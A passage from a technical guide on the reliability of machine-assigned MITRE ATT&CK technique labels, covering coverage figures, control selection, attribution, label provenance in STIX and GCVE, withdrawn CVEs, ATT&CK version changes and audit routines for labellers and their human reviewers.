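Leaving out disputed techniques can inflate the coverage figure too. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used several language models to judge which techniques appear in collections of network traffic, and excluded 12 of 68 techniques (17.6%) because of unresolved disagreements. If a collection covered 28 of the 68 techniques, and none of the excluded ones, the exclusion would raise its coverage from 41% to 50%.

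For the techniques that matter most, a team should run a harmless version of the attack and check whether an alert appears. Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, is one source of tests. Each test covers only one way of using the technique, so it helps to run a few.

### Choosing defences

A team can also look up which defences, or controls, protect against the techniques in a report. In April 2026, Haque and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect the resulting list of controls. They ran 29 labellers on 90 reports about the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j campaigns. For each campaign, they pooled the labels from its reports and looked up the matching controls in a framework of 73 for software supply chains.

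The language models' median F1 rose from 48% on single reports to 60% on reports pooled by campaign, while the trained classifiers' median F1 fell from 59% to 42%. Pooling may not explain either change, because the single-report figures come from an earlier study that used different reports. The classifiers were also trained on one of that study's collections, so they may have scored lower on campaigns because the text was unfamiliar.

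Most labellers gained little after the first 5 to 15 reports. A team would probably need more than that, because the researchers used the reference labels to add the most useful reports first. Longer, more technical reports tended to be the most useful, and readability made little difference.

The labeller with the most consistent results was a language model with retrieval:

| Campaign | Controls on the reference list | Missed by this labeller | Missed by the best rule-based labeller |
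|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 35 | 8 (23%) | 19 (54%) |
| XZ Utils | 32 | 8 (25%) | 21 (66%) |
| Log4j | 38 | 11 (29%) | 33 (87%) |

The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, so a current model would probably miss fewer.

Haque and colleagues conclude that labelling errors grow when the labels are used to list controls, because the best labeller missed only about 10% of the techniques but 23% of the controls. But the 23% is for SolarWinds, where the best language model's recall levelled off at about 75%, so the two figures may not be comparable. If 75% is the right recall figure to use, the model missed about a quarter of both the techniques and the controls. For Log4j, recall levelled off at 87%, which means 13% of the techniques were missed, and even the best labeller missed 21% of the controls, so errors may well have grown there.

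How much a missed technique matters depends on how many others are linked to the same control. Most of the links come from *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which links 29 techniques to intrusion monitoring. A labeller can miss most of them and still recommend that control. But only T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, is linked to the control for the automated systems that build and release software, so a labeller that misses T1190 won't recommend it.

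This also casts doubt on the campaign study's finding that all 29 labellers missed intrusion monitoring in all three campaigns. Each labeller would have had to miss all 29 techniques that applied, which is hard to believe of labellers that found most of the techniques.

False labels, which were common, add controls that the campaign gives no reason to adopt. One of the best labellers proposed 65 false techniques across the three campaigns and missed 31 real ones. The published scores count only missed controls, so a labeller that recommended all 73 controls would score 100%. The results don't show how many unnecessary controls the false techniques added.

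Even if every technique label were correct, people could still disagree about which controls apply to each technique. Hamer and colleagues linked techniques to controls in four different ways, including a language model and a manual review of reports. Agreement among the four methods was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.1). The researchers kept only the 251 of 4,458 possible links that at least three methods supported.

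While a team is listing possible defences, missed labels do more harm than false ones, because somebody can still cross out an unnecessary defence. This reverses once the organisation starts spending money, so before it buys anything, somebody should confirm the techniques behind the recommendation and check that the attack would work on the organisation's own systems.

### Comparing an incident with known groups

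Analysts sometimes compare the techniques in an incident with those that MITRE lists for known attacker groups. A missed label can hide a match, but a false one is worse because it can create a match and lead analysts to investigate the wrong group.

In *Kitten or Panda?* (first released in 2025 as *From IOCs to Group Profiles*), Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) measured how distinctive these lists are. Only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK (34%) had at least one technique that no other group there used. Software was a better clue, since 73% of the groups had at least one program that no other group used, but the share was only 24% in Malpedia, a broader malware database.

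The researchers then combined the two databases and added the vulnerabilities each group had exploited, along with more techniques from threat reports. Of the 807 groups in the combined data, 64% still had no technique, program or vulnerability that was unique to them.

Some techniques that look unique to one group probably aren't, because ATT&CK contains only what somebody has reported, and other groups may use the same technique unnoticed. A labeller that misses a technique in reports about other groups will also make that technique look more distinctive than it is. A false label may make a group appear to specialise in a technique it has never used.

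Research on ransomware suggests that even a combination of techniques often fails to distinguish one group from another. *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (van der Horst, Kho and colleagues, 2025) compared the techniques in 27 incident reports from a security company. Different groups' techniques overlapped substantially, while attacks by the same group often differed. The evidence on differences within a group is thin because only five of the 16 groups had more than one report, although the study also compared the reports with descriptions published by CISA.

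The 20 analysts they interviewed also found techniques too generic to identify a group, and relied more on ransom notes and on details such as file fingerprints and internet addresses. Attackers can easily change many of these details, so they aren't conclusive either. If analysts misidentify the group, the victim could pay a ransom to one under sanctions and risk a fine or prosecution.

A label can mislead even if a technique is unique to one group. Suppose the group is behind 10 of 1,000 incidents and uses the technique in 5 of them. The labeller correctly labels 4 of those 5. It also wrongly proposes the technique in 2% of the other 995 incidents, which adds about 20 false labels. Only 4 of the 24 labelled incidents, or one in six, would be the group's work. An analyst could remove most of the false labels by checking them against the evidence, but would still need other evidence of who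 was responsible.

### Which uses need a confirmed label

Unreviewed labels are good enough when they only suggest where to look and somebody will check before acting.

| Use | What unreviewed labels can do | What a decision also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering alerts and vulnerabilities | Move an item up the queue | Evidence of exploitation, and the value and exposure of the system |
| Counting techniques | Pick out techniques that are far ahead of the rest | A checked sample, including reports without the label |
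| Charting detection | List techniques that may lack a rule | A confirmed label on the rule, and a test attack that triggers it |
| Choosing defences | Suggest controls to consider | Confirmed techniques, and a check that the attack would work on the organisation's systems |
| Identifying the attacker | Find past incidents worth reading | Confirmed techniques, plus malware, infrastructure or a ransom note that points to the same group |

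If a team can confirm only a few labels, it should start with those that would lead it to stop looking. These include the only label that marks an important technique as covered, and any label that seems to identify the attacker.

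## Recording labels in databases

Before relying on a stored label, a team needs to know whether anybody has confirmed it, which the identifier alone doesn't show. An expert may have chosen T1070.004 after reading the server's logs, or a program may have guessed it from one sentence. When a team assigns a label, it should therefore also store the label's provenance, meaning who or what assigned it, from which evidence and under which version of ATT&CK, because these details are hard to reconstruct later.

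### A sample record

The record below is for the sentence about deleted files, where the labeller proposed Data Destruction and the analyst chose File Deletion. The details are fictional. The last column shows where each entry fits in STIX 2.1, a common format for exchanging threat data, as the standards body OASIS Open (2025) defines it.

| What to record | Sample entry | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
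| Record number | label-2041 | `id` |
| Label | T1070.004, File Deletion | A relationship between the attacker and the technique |
| ATT&CK version | 20.1 | No common field |
| Source | Threat report 118, paragraph 6 | `external_references` |
| Evidence passage | "the attackers deleted several files" | No common field, but a Note can hold it |
| Labeller's suggestion | T1485, Data Destruction, score 0.81 | No common field |
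| Labeller | Names and versions of the model and prompt | No common field |
| Assigned by | Analyst 7, 3 December 2026 | `created_by_ref` for the organisation, `created` for the date |
| Confidence | 70 out of 100 | `confidence` |
| Review status | Analyst saw the suggestion first; no second review | No common field |
| Remaining doubt | The report doesn't name the deleted files | A Note |
| Withdrawn | No | `revoked` |
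| Copies sent to | Detection team, partner database | No common field |

Several of the most useful STIX fields are optional. If `created_by_ref` is missing, the source is undefined, and if `confidence` is missing, the reader can't assume any particular level. A valid STIX record can therefore be little more than a link between an attacker and a technique. Teams can add their own fields as extensions, but a partner's software may ignore them.

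The ATT&CK version is easy to overlook. The STIX field `spec_version` refers to the version of STIX, not ATT&CK. The STIX standard recommends that software treat a reference to an object as a reference to the latest version of that object it has. If MITRE rewrites the definition of File Deletion, an old label will point to the new definition, and nobody will know which definition the analyst used unless the team recorded the ATT&CK version.

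Labels that people assign need a review status too. Das and colleagues store each of their 150 reports as a table of entities and a table of the links between them. Each entity has four fields, for its identifier, type, name and description, and none of them shows whether the report had an extra check. The team gave 25 reports that check and corrected almost a quarter of their technique labels. If the other reports have the same error rate, about 260 of their 1,126 labels also need correction.

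For vulnerabilities, a newer standard fills some of the gaps in STIX. It comes from GCVE, an initiative that Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, calls decentralised because the participating organisations issue identifiers and publish records themselves. In May 2026, GCVE added an optional annotation for work that involved AI. The current version of the standard (GCVE, 2026) lets a publisher state how much AI contributed (none, assisted, augmented or generated), whether a person reviewed the result (none, partial or full), and which models were used. There is no dedicated field for the evidence, the labeller's confidence or the ATT&CK version.

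Even "full" review can mean different things, so the sample record also states whether the analyst saw the suggestion before choosing a label.

Software that doesn't support the GCVE annotation can discard it, so a program could copy a machine's guess without the note that it was a guess. Keeping unconfirmed suggestions in a separate field from confirmed labels is safer, because software that reads only the confirmed field never picks up the suggestions.

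### Labels derived from tables

CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre, keeps one kind of automatic label in a separate column because so many of these labels are wrong. A program generates them from published tables that link three catalogues: CWE, which sorts vulnerabilities into classes of weakness; CAPEC, which lists general patterns of attack; and ATT&CK, which lists techniques. The program looks up a CVE's weakness class, collects every attack pattern linked to that class, and then collects every technique linked to those patterns, without using the vulnerability's description.

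*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* analyzed the 2024 file of CVE2CAPEC, a public database built this way. Of the file's 39,156 CVEs, 88.3% had at least one technique. These labelled CVEs had a median of 8 techniques and a mean of 13.3, for a total of about 460,000 labels. More than 7,000 CVEs had 20 or more techniques.

The most common label, T1574.007 (Path Interception by PATH Environment Variable), appeared on 53% of the labelled CVEs. An attacker who uses this technique puts a malicious program in a folder that the computer searches before the real program's folder. The technique is fairly specialised, so it is implausible that more than half of a year's vulnerabilities enable it.

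CVE-2024-21732 shows how such labels arise. It is a cross-site scripting vulnerability, which lets an attacker run a script in a website visitor's browser.

1. The CVE's record places it in CWE-79, the class for cross-site scripting.
2. The tables lead from CWE-79 to 48 CAPEC attack patterns.
3. Those patterns lead to techniques that include T1027 (Obfuscated Files or Information), T1574.006 and T1574.007.

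CIRCL found that none of these three techniques is related to cross-site scripting. The program gives the same techniques to every CVE in a vulnerability class, whatever the description contains. Each link in the tables may be reasonable by itself, since attackers may use a certain pattern against some vulnerabilities in the class, and that pattern may sometimes involve a certain technique. That doesn't mean every vulnerability in the class enables the technique.

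A reviewer could remove the wrong labels, but checking 460,000 labels at two minutes each would take more than 15,000 hours. CIRCL excludes these labels from training and suggests narrower uses for them, such as limiting which techniques a labeller may propose.

The tables can also distort tests of labellers. Some public collections of labelled CVEs come from the same chain, so a labeller that reproduces the chain's mistakes will score well on them. The weakness class at the start of the chain may now be a guess too. When a CVE has no weakness class, OpenCVE, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, uses AI to infer one from the description. If another program then applies the tables, one wrong class could produce dozens of wrong technique labels.

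### When stored labels become training data

Suppose a labeller often misses a rare technique, and the team stores its output without review. A new labeller later trained on the database learns to miss the technique too, because many examples of that behaviour lack the right label. Its output then goes into the same database. This feedback loop can continue unnoticed because the new suggestions agree with the stored labels.

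CIRCL tested one round of this process. It used a language model, Qwen 3.5, to label CVEs that no expert had labelled, then added these labels to the training data for its own classifier. On the test CVEs, only 43% of Qwen's labels matched the experts', and Qwen found 36% of the labels the experts had assigned. The table shows averages over five training runs, all tested against expert labels.

| Training data | Recall@5 | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
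|---|---|---|---|
| 972 expert-labelled CVEs | 0.673 | 0.177 | 0.410 |
| The same, plus 297 machine-labelled CVEs | 0.655 | 0.169 | 0.404 |
| The same, plus 984 machine-labelled CVEs | 0.651 | 0.151 | 0.427 |

Doubling the training data with machine labels did not help analysts who use the top five suggestions. The fall in recall@5 is small enough to be due to chance, and recall@5 rose slightly when CIRCL repeated the test with a different base model. The fall in macro-F1 is more convincing because it appeared with both base models. It suggests the classifier got worse at rare techniques, while the slight rise in micro-F1 suggests it may have got better at common ones.

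However, part of the fall in macro-F1 could come from the scoring. The extra CVEs brought more techniques above the minimum number of examples, so the classifier had to choose from a longer list, and macro-F1 was averaged over that list. Adding ten techniques with an F1 of zero to the original 57 would lower the average from 0.177 to 0.151, even if the classifier did just as well on the original techniques as before.

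A single CVE suggests that the damage was at least partly real. The experts had assigned Server Software Component and OS Credential Dumping to CVE-2021-44077, the Zoho help-desk vulnerability, but the score for the first fell from 0.58 to 0.45 and the second dropped from eighth place to seventeenth.

More expert labels clearly helped. Adding the last 250 or so expert-labelled CVEs raised recall@5 by 0.017, whereas adding the 297 machine-labelled CVEs lowered it by 0.018. A team with a few spare weeks of expert time should therefore use it to label more CVEs, ideally ones involving rare techniques.

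Two earlier versions of the experiment had given opposite results. In a single run, adding the 297 machine-labelled CVEs lowered recall@5 from 0.683 to 0.633. Averaged over five runs, the same addition seemed to raise it from 0.641 to 0.670. In both versions, CIRCL still used the test data to choose the classifier's best version, which created noise as large as the effect it was looking for. When CIRCL repeated the five runs, the classifier with machine labels scored 0.670 again, but the one with only expert labels scored 0.682, so the apparent gain had come from the expert-only classifier's unusually low score in the first five runs.

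CIRCL tried only one language model for the extra labels, and a better one might produce labels worth adding. But the experiment covered only one round, and the labels came from a different model than the one being trained. A labeller trained on its own output over several rounds could do worse, since its mistakes would be repeatedly treated as correct labels.

The simplest protection is to leave unreviewed labels out of training, which requires the database to record each label's review status. Suggestions that an analyst accepted should form a separate group. They are better than raw model output, but analysts accept some wrong labels and overlook missing ones, so a team should test whether training on them helps.

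### Machine suggestions in public databases

Public vulnerability databases have a strong reason to automate. On 15 April 2026, NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), stopped trying to add details such as severity scores to every CVE (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear the backlog. It now prioritizes the CVEs likely to matter most and is developing automated systems.

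Two days later, GCVE promoted its own alternative, a classifier called VLAI that estimates a vulnerability's severity from its description. Its estimated accuracy is 82.89%, which would mean wrong severities for about 7,200 of 42,000 CVEs. That makes it useful for a first sorting but not much more, and GCVE presents it that way. In May, GCVE began publishing files of records with these estimates added. The files leave the original data intact and mark each estimate as AI-generated with a review status of "none".

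Those are severity estimates. The clearest public example for technique labels is CIRCL's Vulnerability-Lookup website, which runs the classifier trained only on expert labels. Every vulnerability page has an ATT&CK tab with ranked suggestions and their scores, under a banner that labels them as AI-generated and not verified by an analyst. *Beyond CVEs* (Dulaunoy and Bonhomme, 2025) lists national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the users of the software behind the site, though they may not all show the ATT&CK suggestions.

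The banner can stop a reader from mistaking a suggestion for an expert's label, and it gives a careful analyst a reason to open MITRE's definition. It can't show which suggestions are wrong. The scores beside the suggestions are only a rough guide, because CIRCL gave rare techniques extra weight during training, which tends to raise those techniques' scores.

CIRCL did not measure how the banner affects the people who see it. It may have little effect, since participants in the medical labelling experiment ignored the warnings on low-confidence labels, and analysts at the American university often deleted their AI tool's stated uncertainty. People can also easily stop noticing a banner that is identical on every page. Copying "T1133" into a spreadsheet leaves the banner behind, so the warning has to be in the data as well.

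A yes-or-no "AI" tag may become less useful as automation spreads. Black Duck, which sells a vulnerability database, is retiring the "AI-Assisted" tag it introduced in March 2024, now that AI is part of its normal process, though it says its analysts still review the records. If nearly every record involves AI, customers learn very little from the tag, but they would still benefit from knowing which fields a person checked.

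### Withdrawing a label that others have copied

Databases copy records from one another. In February 2026, for example, GCVE upgraded its public database so it could synchronise records with other organisations. A wrong label can spread the same way, and each copy then has to be corrected separately.

Nobody seems to have measured how well corrections to technique labels spread, but there is some evidence on how well withdrawals of whole CVEs do. When the organisation that issued a CVE withdraws it, the official record changes to "rejected". Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* reports how several databases showed 26 rejected CVEs on 30 October 2026. The CVEs were about Open WebUI's own software, a chat interface for AI models.

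| Database | Shown as active | Marked as rejected | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulmon | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| SentinelOne | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| INCIBE-CERT | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Rapid7 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| BaseFortify | 0 | 26 | 0 |

Open WebUI has an obvious interest in getting these entries removed and chose which databases to list, so the table can't show how common the problem is. But other pages support the general point. The original claim in CVE-2024-7959, one of the 26, was that attackers could make the software send requests to any address. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2024-7959* shows the withdrawal notice and the removal of the severity score. OpenCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2024-7959* (2025), also has the notice but still gives a score of 7.7 and repeats the original claim.

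AI summaries can make this worse. According to Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs*, BaseFortify's page for the same CVE shows a "rejected" badge beside an AI-generated summary of how to exploit the vulnerability. The page also has a diagram linking the CVE to CAPEC attack patterns. Open WebUI says this happens because the withdrawal appears as a sentence in the description while the score, affected versions and attack patterns stay filled in, so a language model summarising the record describes the vulnerability as real. Software should check the record's status before generating anything from it.

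Technique labels are harder to withdraw than CVEs because there is no official list of withdrawn labels, whereas anyone can look up a CVE's official status. STIX helps only partly. Its `revoked` field marks a record as no longer valid, but only the record's creator may set it. An organisation that changes a record before passing it on has to give the new version its own `id`, so revoking the original doesn't revoke the altered copy. The standard recommends a "derived-from" link between the two but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify how software should handle revoked records, so a partner could follow the standard and still display the label.

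An organisation that spots a wrong label in someone else's data can publish a STIX Opinion object, which records how strongly it disagrees and why. This is better than just deleting the label from its own copy, because others can see the objection.

A team that has already shared a wrong label can correct it in four steps:

1. Mark the record as withdrawn, with the date, the reason and any replacement label. Don't delete it, because partners' software may not notice that a record has disappeared.
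2. Notify everybody on the record's list of copies and ask them to confirm the change.
3. Follow any "derived-from" links to altered copies and contact their owners.
4. Update whatever used the label, such as technique counts, coverage charts, summaries and training data.

What partners' users see is also worth checking. After Open WebUI contacted one database, its operators confirmed that their data feed carried the status "Rejected" but their web page did not show it.

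### Retired and replaced techniques

A correct label can also go out of date when MITRE revises ATT&CK. The current release of ATT&CK is 20.1, an update to version 20, which MITRE published on 13 October 2026. MITRE calls a technique "revoked" if another entry has replaced it and "deprecated" if it has retired the technique without a replacement. A "deleted" entry no longer appears in the data.

Some replacements are little more than a change of name. In version 19 (April 2026), MITRE replaced Default Credentials in its catalogue for industrial systems with a sub-technique called Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials. Software can convert these labels by following the links that MITRE publishes from old entries to new ones. Without conversion, the same behaviour has two identifiers. If 20 reports use the old one and 15 use the new one, a ranking will list two moderately common techniques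 instead of one that appears in 35 reports.

The split of Defense Evasion, also in version 19, is harder to handle. The identifier TA0005 now means Stealth, and Defense Impairment has the new identifier TA0112 (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). A record from 2025 with the tactic TA0005 and no ATT&CK version therefore appears to mean that the attacker was hiding, although the attacker may have been switching off security software. MITRE divided the two tactics by the attacker's intent, and some techniques belong to both, so somebody has to reread the evidence to choose the right tactic for records of those techniques.

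Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes how one security product flags rules that have the old Defense Evasion tactic or a revoked technique, such as T1562, Impair Defenses. Users can then find these rules and choose new labels.

*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* recommends that teams treat any such migration as a change to the data that needs review, and keep the original identifiers. How much review depends on what MITRE changed:

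| Change in ATT&CK | What software can do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new entry replaces an old one with the same meaning | Convert the label | Check a sample |
| MITRE splits an entry | List the candidates | Reread the evidence and choose |
| MITRE retires an entry without a replacement | Flag the label | Look for another technique that fits, or keep the old label with its version |
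| MITRE adds a narrower or better-fitting entry | Flag labels for related techniques | Reread those that matter most |
| MITRE revises a definition | Flag the label | Check that the evidence still fits |

Keeping the old identifier is useful even after MITRE removes a technique, because MITRE sometimes brings one back. In version 20, it restored a technique for mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11, and a year earlier it restored another last included in version 6. A team that had deleted its old labels would have to find those cases again.

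Rereading the 2,642 Defense Evasion sentences behind the JPMorganChase models would take about 88 hours at two minutes each. If the records also include the technique, software can convert those whose technique now belongs to only one of the new tactics. For the rest, two minutes is realistic only if the database stores the evidence passage with the label, because finding the original report and searching it again would take an analyst much longer.

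## Monitoring the labeller and its reviewers

A labeller that passed its local test can get worse when its provider updates the model, and analysts can become less careful after months of good suggestions. A wrong label looks like any other in the database, so a team has to keep measuring both the labeller and its reviewers to notice either change.

The routine below would suit a team that reviews about 1,000 suggestions a month. The amounts are based on judgement, and no published study has tested the whole routine in a SOC.

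| Check | Amount | Owner | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of accepted labels | 100 a month | Lead analyst | Tested on research datasets; common in SOCs, but with no published measure of its effect |
| Label whole reports without seeing the suggestions | 4 a month | All analysts in turn | Tested in medical labelling and on research datasets |
| Put seeded errors in the queue | 20 a month | SOC manager | Tested in a phishing experiment, not as a routine |
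| Check the overrides | All of them | An analyst who didn't make them | Only recommended |
| Repeat the local test | After every change | The engineer who runs the labeller | Only recommended |

Nobody should audit labels that they accepted themselves. The lead analyst should also keep separate results for each technique.

### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of suggestions that analysts reject or change. It says very little about quality. Suppose the labeller makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and analysts override 40. The override rate is 4% in every row of this table:

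| What the 40 overrides were | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|
| 40 wrong suggestions replaced with right labels | 60 |
| 20 of these corrections, and 20 right suggestions replaced with wrong labels | 100 |
| 40 right suggestions replaced with wrong labels | 140 |

In the middle row, the team has spent more than 30 hours on review and has exactly as many wrong labels as before.

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the labeller may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely. Suppose the labeller used to make 100 errors in every 1,000 labels, and analysts caught 40 of them and overrode nothing else. Overrides would fall to 20 if the labeller now made 50 errors and analysts still caught 40% of them, leaving 30 wrong labels. They would also fall to 20 if it still made 100 errors and analysts caught only 20%, leaving 80.

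A team needs to measure the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch and the share of right ones they overturn. A second analyst can measure the share overturned by checking every override, which would take about 80 minutes for 40 overrides at two minutes each. Measuring the share caught requires audits and seeded errors, because nobody has a list of the wrong suggestions that reviewers accepted.

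### How many accepted labels to audit

Suppose an auditor checks 300 accepted labels at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the team checks 300 labels and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

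This audit takes about ten hours. Its result holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong label. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.2%. The result applies only to the period and the version of the labeller that the sample came from, and it covers all techniques together. If six of the 300 labels were T1036, Masquerading, finding no errors among those six would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for that technique. For techniques that matter, the auditor should sample extra labels and report the results separately.

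Few teams will find zero errors, given how current labellers perform, so it is more useful to check each month whether the error rate has risen. Suppose 5% of accepted labels are normally wrong, and the team checks 100 a month and investigates if it finds 10 or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 5%, the team would still investigate in about 3% of months, or once every three years. If the rate tripled to 15%, the team would notice within the month about 94% of the time. A rise to 8% would usually go unnoticed for much longer, so the team should also add up the results over several months.

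### Looking for missing labels

To find techniques that nobody recorded, an analyst has to label a report from scratch and compare the result with the stored record, because an audit of accepted labels will miss them.

Suppose the stored records for several reports contain 60 labels, and an analyst who hasn't seen them finds 50. Forty labels are in both sets, and every label in either set is correct. The stored records include 40 of the analyst's 50, or 80%, so the true total is probably about 60 / 0.8 = 75. The records are missing about 15 labels, and the analyst found only 10 of them.

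The calculation assumes that the analyst and the original process miss different things. But both are likely to miss behaviour that a report only implies, so 15 is probably too low, though still a better estimate than 10.

These reports also show how well analysts label unaided, provided the team chooses them at random before anybody sees a suggestion. A senior analyst can settle the differences between the two sets of labels without knowing which came from the labeller. If the assisted labels are no better and the tool saves little time, the team has no reason to keep it.

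### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a suggestion known to be wrong, placed in the queue to test whether reviewers catch it. Bono seeded false verdicts in the Microsoft phishing trial, but that was a single experiment, and nobody has published results from a SOC that uses seeded errors routinely.

The best source of seeded errors is the labeller's own past mistakes. Invented errors, such as labelling a phishing email as firmware corruption, are too easy to spot and make reviewers look better than they are. Some seeds should be omissions, where the manager removes a correct suggestion and sees whether the reviewer adds it back. Others should be suggestions that an expert has already confirmed as correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

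Twenty seeds a month give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 14, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful team from one that accepts nearly everything, but far too imprecise to rank individual analysts. Using the results for discipline would also be unwise, because analysts who fear missing a seed may start to overturn correct labels.

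Analysts should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which items they are. The software must also remove each seed before it reaches the database or a partner organisation, so that the monitoring system doesn't publish its own false labels.

### Retesting and going back to manual work

The team should repeat its local test whenever the model, the prompt, the threshold, the technique descriptions used for retrieval or the ATT&CK version changes. *Trusting the Tool* points out that companies can change their online models without renaming them, so a quarterly test is sensible even when nothing seems to have changed. After an ATT&CK update, someone must revise the reference labels before the test is run, or it will count correct labels from the new catalogue as errors.

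Analysts can also change a tool themselves. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts kept several named versions of the AI companion's instructions and switched versions between investigations. This made the tool more useful to them, but a test of one version is only weak evidence about the others. The researchers logged which version produced each draft, and a labeller's logs should also include this.

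A team should decide in advance what will make it stop using suggestions. Reasonable triggers include:

- The monthly audit finds 10 or more errors in 100 labels, and a second sample confirms the rise.
- Reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors over a quarter.
- The labeller fails its local test after a change, or somebody changes it without a test.
- A wrong label contributes to a serious decision, such as leaving an important technique without a detection rule.
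- The average number of suggestions per report suddenly doubles or halves, and nobody can explain why.

The lead analyst should be able to stop the labeller without asking permission, either entirely or only for certain techniques. If the labeller starts to confuse Data Destruction with File Deletion, for example, analysts can label those two techniques by hand and keep the other suggestions. If reviewers are missing too many wrong labels, turning off suggestions for a few weeks may help, but so may a shorter queue. Suggestions should return only after the labeller passes the local test again or the reviewers' catch rate recovers.

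Somebody also has to recheck the labels the team has accepted since the last good audit. This is practical only if each label's record shows which version of the labeller proposed it.

Manual work has limits too. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Dropzone AI survey which found that SOCs never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts. Dropzone sells software that investigates alerts, so it has an interest in a high figure. But a team that can't label every report by hand needs to decide beforehand which ones it will drop while the labeller is stopped.

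### What SOC staff worry about

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine engineers, three people who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. All had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

Participants rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: hallucination, bias, declining model performance, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews. The list may have made some risks seem more important, but participants gave concrete reasons for worrying about over-reliance. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," and participants feared that an analyst who trusts a wrong answer will let a real attack through.

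A SOC manager described how people could gradually stop checking the model's output without ever deciding to. They find that the model works well, so they skip the review "because it's easier", and then skip it again. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. Some also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

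These are opinions about why people over-rely on AI, and the researchers didn't measure how often it happened. Participants may also have exaggerated how carefully they check, because few people like to describe themselves as careless. For the same reason, when participants admit to being careless, they are more believable than when they say they check carefully.

Many of the safeguards participants favoured existed only as plans. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents, but only one had used it. Nobody had fine-tuned a model. Using a second model to check the first, regular awareness training and automatic tests before each change were also only ideas. The main safeguard in use was human review, and one engineer said that experienced colleagues cross-checked the model's output by hand. However, participants also said that the people doing this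 checking gradually stop.

A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack. For a labeller, this would mean proposing more techniques. That makes sense up to a point, but it also gives tired reviewers more wrong suggestions to reject, and after rejecting several in a row they may reject the next without reading it.

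Participants also disagreed about who should use these tools. Many saw them as most helpful to junior staff, while some argued that only experts can reliably spot the errors. Both could be true, in which case junior staff would save the most time with a labeller but also most need somebody to check their work.

### What the surveys add

In the *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, published by SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them without one. A team without a defined workflow can't easily run the checks above, because it may not know which labels came from a machine.

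Crowley (2026) also criticises the measure that SOCs report most often, the number of incidents they handle. It has ranked first for ten years, and 70% of the survey's respondents use it. A rising count could mean better detection or more attacks. A SOC used to reporting this number could easily adopt the override rate, which has the same weakness.

The other survey, which is about AI specifically, found that the share of practitioners who had seen significant failures in threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026 (SANS Institute, 2026). Active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, according to the full report, Bromiley's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026). The tools haven't necessarily got worse, since more teams will see AI fail when more of them use it for more tasks.

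The 78% shouldn't be read as the share of all organisations either. According to Bromiley, all 536 respondents worked at organisations that were using AI or planning to, although this seems inconsistent with the 4% who had no plans to adopt it. The sponsors include Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell AI security products.

About two thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These figures cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, and there is no count of how often the tools were right.

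The answers about measurement are more useful here:

| What teams do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Track time and cost savings | 45% |
| Track precision | 37% |
| Track recall | 25% |
| Review the AI's performance periodically | 52% |
| Run the AI in parallel with older systems | 41% |

Only a quarter of respondents track recall, so most teams wouldn't notice if their AI started to miss more threats. 49% were confident in AI-generated threat classification without a person involved, the highest figure for any task in the survey, compared with 30% for confirming a real threat. Threat classification is broader than technique labelling, but it is the closest category in the survey. Respondents seem most willing to skip review for tasks like labelling, where a mistake can go unnoticed longest.

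Teams that read and label threat reports have little time for monitoring. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 401 security professionals, in which most formal threat intelligence teams had fewer than four full-time staff. Of the organisations, 45% used AI in this work, mainly to summarise and write reports, and 49% gathered no systematic feedback on whether their programme was effective.

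### A second model as checker

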